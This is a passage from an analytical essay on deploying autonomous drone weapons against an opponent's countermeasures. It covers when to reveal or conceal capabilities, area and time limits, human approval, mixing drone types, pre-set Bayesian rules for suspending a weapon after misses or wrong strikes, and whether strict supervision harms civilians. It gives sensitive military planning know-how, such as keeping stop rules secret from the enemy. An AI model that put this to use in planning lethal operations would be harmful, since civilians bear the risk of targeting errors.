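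The opponent's response time is therefore crucial. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (2024) studies when to reveal a hidden sensor to an opponent who may be able to attack it at once, after a delay, or never. A deployer might similarly keep its drones' thermal cameras off until a major attack. If the opponent needs three weeks to make heated decoys and the attack lasts one week, revealing the cameras does the deployer little harm in that battle.

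Sometimes a government wants its opponent to know about a weapon. Mahnken (2021), in *Selective Disclosure*, recalls that the United States revealed its F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft late in the Cold War, partly to make the Soviet Union spend money on a problem it couldn't easily solve. Mahnken recommends hiding capabilities that an opponent can counter quickly and cheaply, and considering disclosure of those that would take great effort to counter. By that standard, a military should keep a drone secret if an enemy could defeat it with a new coat of paint.

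Green and Long similarly find in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when the adversary's ability to counter it is in doubt. Proof of a weapon deters better than a rumour, but it also helps the opponent prepare. War on the Rocks quotes Work's summary of Pentagon policy when he was deputy secretary: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

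### Limits short of refusal

A commander who doubts weapon A can still use it within limits. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the US directive requires human judgement over the use of force but does not require a person in the loop for every attack. A commander can exercise that judgement before launch, even with a missile that nobody can call back. An article on the Federalist Society's *Advancements in Drone Warfare Create New Challenges in Fielding Lethal Autonomous Weapons* page similarly argues that programming a drone in advance with limits on area and time may satisfy the directive. Work's principles also confine autonomous action to an authorised area and period.

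In the example with a weight of 5, suppose the commander sends A only to places with a fifth of the usual civilian traffic, and that wrong strikes by both A and B fall in proportion. Or suppose a person must approve each of A's strikes, and stops 80 per cent of the wrong ones but also rejects 10 per cent of the real targets.

| How the commander uses A | A's score, no countermeasure | A's score, with countermeasure | B's score | A is better while the chance of the countermeasure is below |
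|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without limits | 0.75 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 35% |
| Only where there are few civilians | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 53% |
| With human approval | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 50% |
| With human approval, but jamming stops half the strikes | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.45 | Never |

Limiting the area where the system may attack and requiring human approval for attacks help about equally until the opponent starts jamming. Approval depends on a radio link and the area limit does not, so jamming does not weaken the limit in the same way. However, the area limit protects civilians only if the commander knows where they are, and it prevents the system from attacking targets outside the area.

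Limiting the search time makes it less likely that civilians will arrive after the last reconnaissance flight. It also gives the opponent less time to move decoys into place.

Limits on target type work best when the targets look unlike anything civilian. Horowitz thinks it is easier to show that a weapon can identify enemy ships or aircraft than to show that it can judge whether a person is a combatant. He also says autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly on a "cleaner" battlefield, and expects an autonomous tank to need more oversight because it would meet a wider variety of situations. A deployer could let A attack tracked missile launchers but not lorries. This would reduce the number of ordinary vehicles that A could mistake for a target, though a well-made decoy launcher could still attract fire.

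The commander can also mix weapons. *Optimum Allocation of Effort for Deterrence* (Phipps and Karp, 1962), a US Navy study of nuclear forces, compared buying only the most cost-effective weapon with buying several types. It found that a mixture is generally best if a given enemy effort defeats a fixed percentage of the weapons of one type, however many there are. If that effort defeats a fixed number, the buyer should put all the money into the best single type.

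Camouflage mostly defeats a percentage of the weapons sent against it. If a pattern hides a lorry from 75 per cent of drones of one type, sending more of those drones doesn't change the percentage. Decoys come closer to defeating a fixed number of weapons when each decoy is destroyed by one munition.

Phipps and Karp's basic formula shows how much a mixture of drone types can help. Suppose a deployer can afford 100 drones of one type, and the opponent can spend enough on countermeasures to leave only 25 of them effective. If the deployer instead spends half its money on a second type that costs 50 per cent more, it gets 50 of the first type and 33 of the second. If each type needs its own countermeasure, and both are equally hard to counter, the opponent has to divide its spending. Even with the best possible split, about 41 of the 83 drones remain effective, compared with 25 of the original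 100.

The gain disappears if one countermeasure defeats both types of drone. This can happen even when the drones come from different suppliers, if their recognition models come from the same public detector. The deployer should therefore choose drones with different sensors and separately trained models.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Work's principle about acting on evidence of failure doesn't define how much evidence is enough. A commander who decides before launch what evidence would call for action is less likely to explain away early failures during a battle.

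Suppose the commander believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the opponent has fitted the countermeasure to all its vehicles, and a 90 per cent chance that it has fitted it to none. With a weight of 5, weapon B becomes better once the chance that the countermeasure is fitted exceeds 35 per cent. The countermeasure makes a wrong strike eight times as likely (8 per cent against 1) and a flight that hits nothing about 3.3 times as likely (62 per cent against 19). After seeing either result, the commander can multiply the original odds of 1 to 9 by the corresponding factor.

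| Result of the first flights | Chance that the countermeasure is in use |
|---|---|
| None yet | 10% |
| One miss | 27% |
| Two misses | 54% |
| One wrong strike | 47% |
| One miss, then one hit | 12% |

In this case, the commander could switch to B after a single wrong strike or two misses at the start. This rule will sometimes cause an unnecessary switch, because two flights in a row would miss about 4 per cent of the time even without a countermeasure. But an unnecessary switch loses less per engagement (0.30) than continuing with A against the countermeasure (0.55).

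Such a rule works only if someone can see the results. If the drones have no link and don't return, the commander can launch them in batches and send a reconnaissance drone to check what each batch hit. With the countermeasure in use, a hundred drones launched together would make about eight wrong strikes before anyone could react, while a first batch of ten would probably make no more than one.

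The conditions should also cover the warning signs listed in the test report, some of which can appear before anyone is hurt. They should name who can suspend the weapon without asking permission and what evidence is needed to return it to service, such as a successful test of new software against the suspected countermeasure. The deployer has to keep the exact rule secret, because an opponent who knew that two misses would ground the drones could hide two vehicles very well and not bother hiding the rest.

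### Whether caution makes things worse

Work argues that strict supervision could harm the civilians it is meant to protect. If every autonomous weapon needed a person able to stop it at any moment, commanders might use less precise, unguided weapons instead. Supervising each of the CBU-105's 40 small munitions, for instance, would take 40 operators, who would have only seconds to decide. Half of the bombs that the United States dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their aim point, while guided weapons now typically miss by tens of feet or less. Work also cites an analysis of Afghanistan in which mistaken identification, mostly by people, caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted.

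The worked example supports part of this objection. Suppose the alternative to A is unguided artillery instead of B, and the artillery hits the target 20 per cent of the time and something else 5 per cent of the time. With a weight of 5, the artillery scores −0.05, and A is better unless the chance of the countermeasure exceeds 94 per cent. A commander who chose artillery over A because of a 40 per cent chance of the countermeasure would put more civilians at risk, because A's wrong strikes would average 3.8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the artillery.

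But the commander may not have to fire either weapon, and holding fire scores zero. With a weight of 20 and a 40 per cent chance of the countermeasure, A scores −0.16 and the artillery −0.80, so A is better than the artillery but holding fire is better than both. If the target is about to attack someone, holding fire scores less than zero, because the commander should include the harm the attack would do.

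Work's accuracy figures also concern a different kind of error from the one most deception causes. Guidance brings a weapon closer to its aim point, whereas a decoy or a computed pattern changes what the weapon aims at. If a drone mistakes a bus for a tank, accurate guidance will direct it to the bus. The Afghan figures show that people often misidentify targets, but not that software would do better against an opponent trying to fool it.

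The objection also doesn't apply to every form of caution. Work opposes a blanket rule requiring live supervision, but his own principles include limiting the area and time in which a weapon operates, and acting when it behaves in unintended ways. These measures don't push a commander towards unguided bombs, because the commander can still use the guided weapon wherever the evidence supports it.
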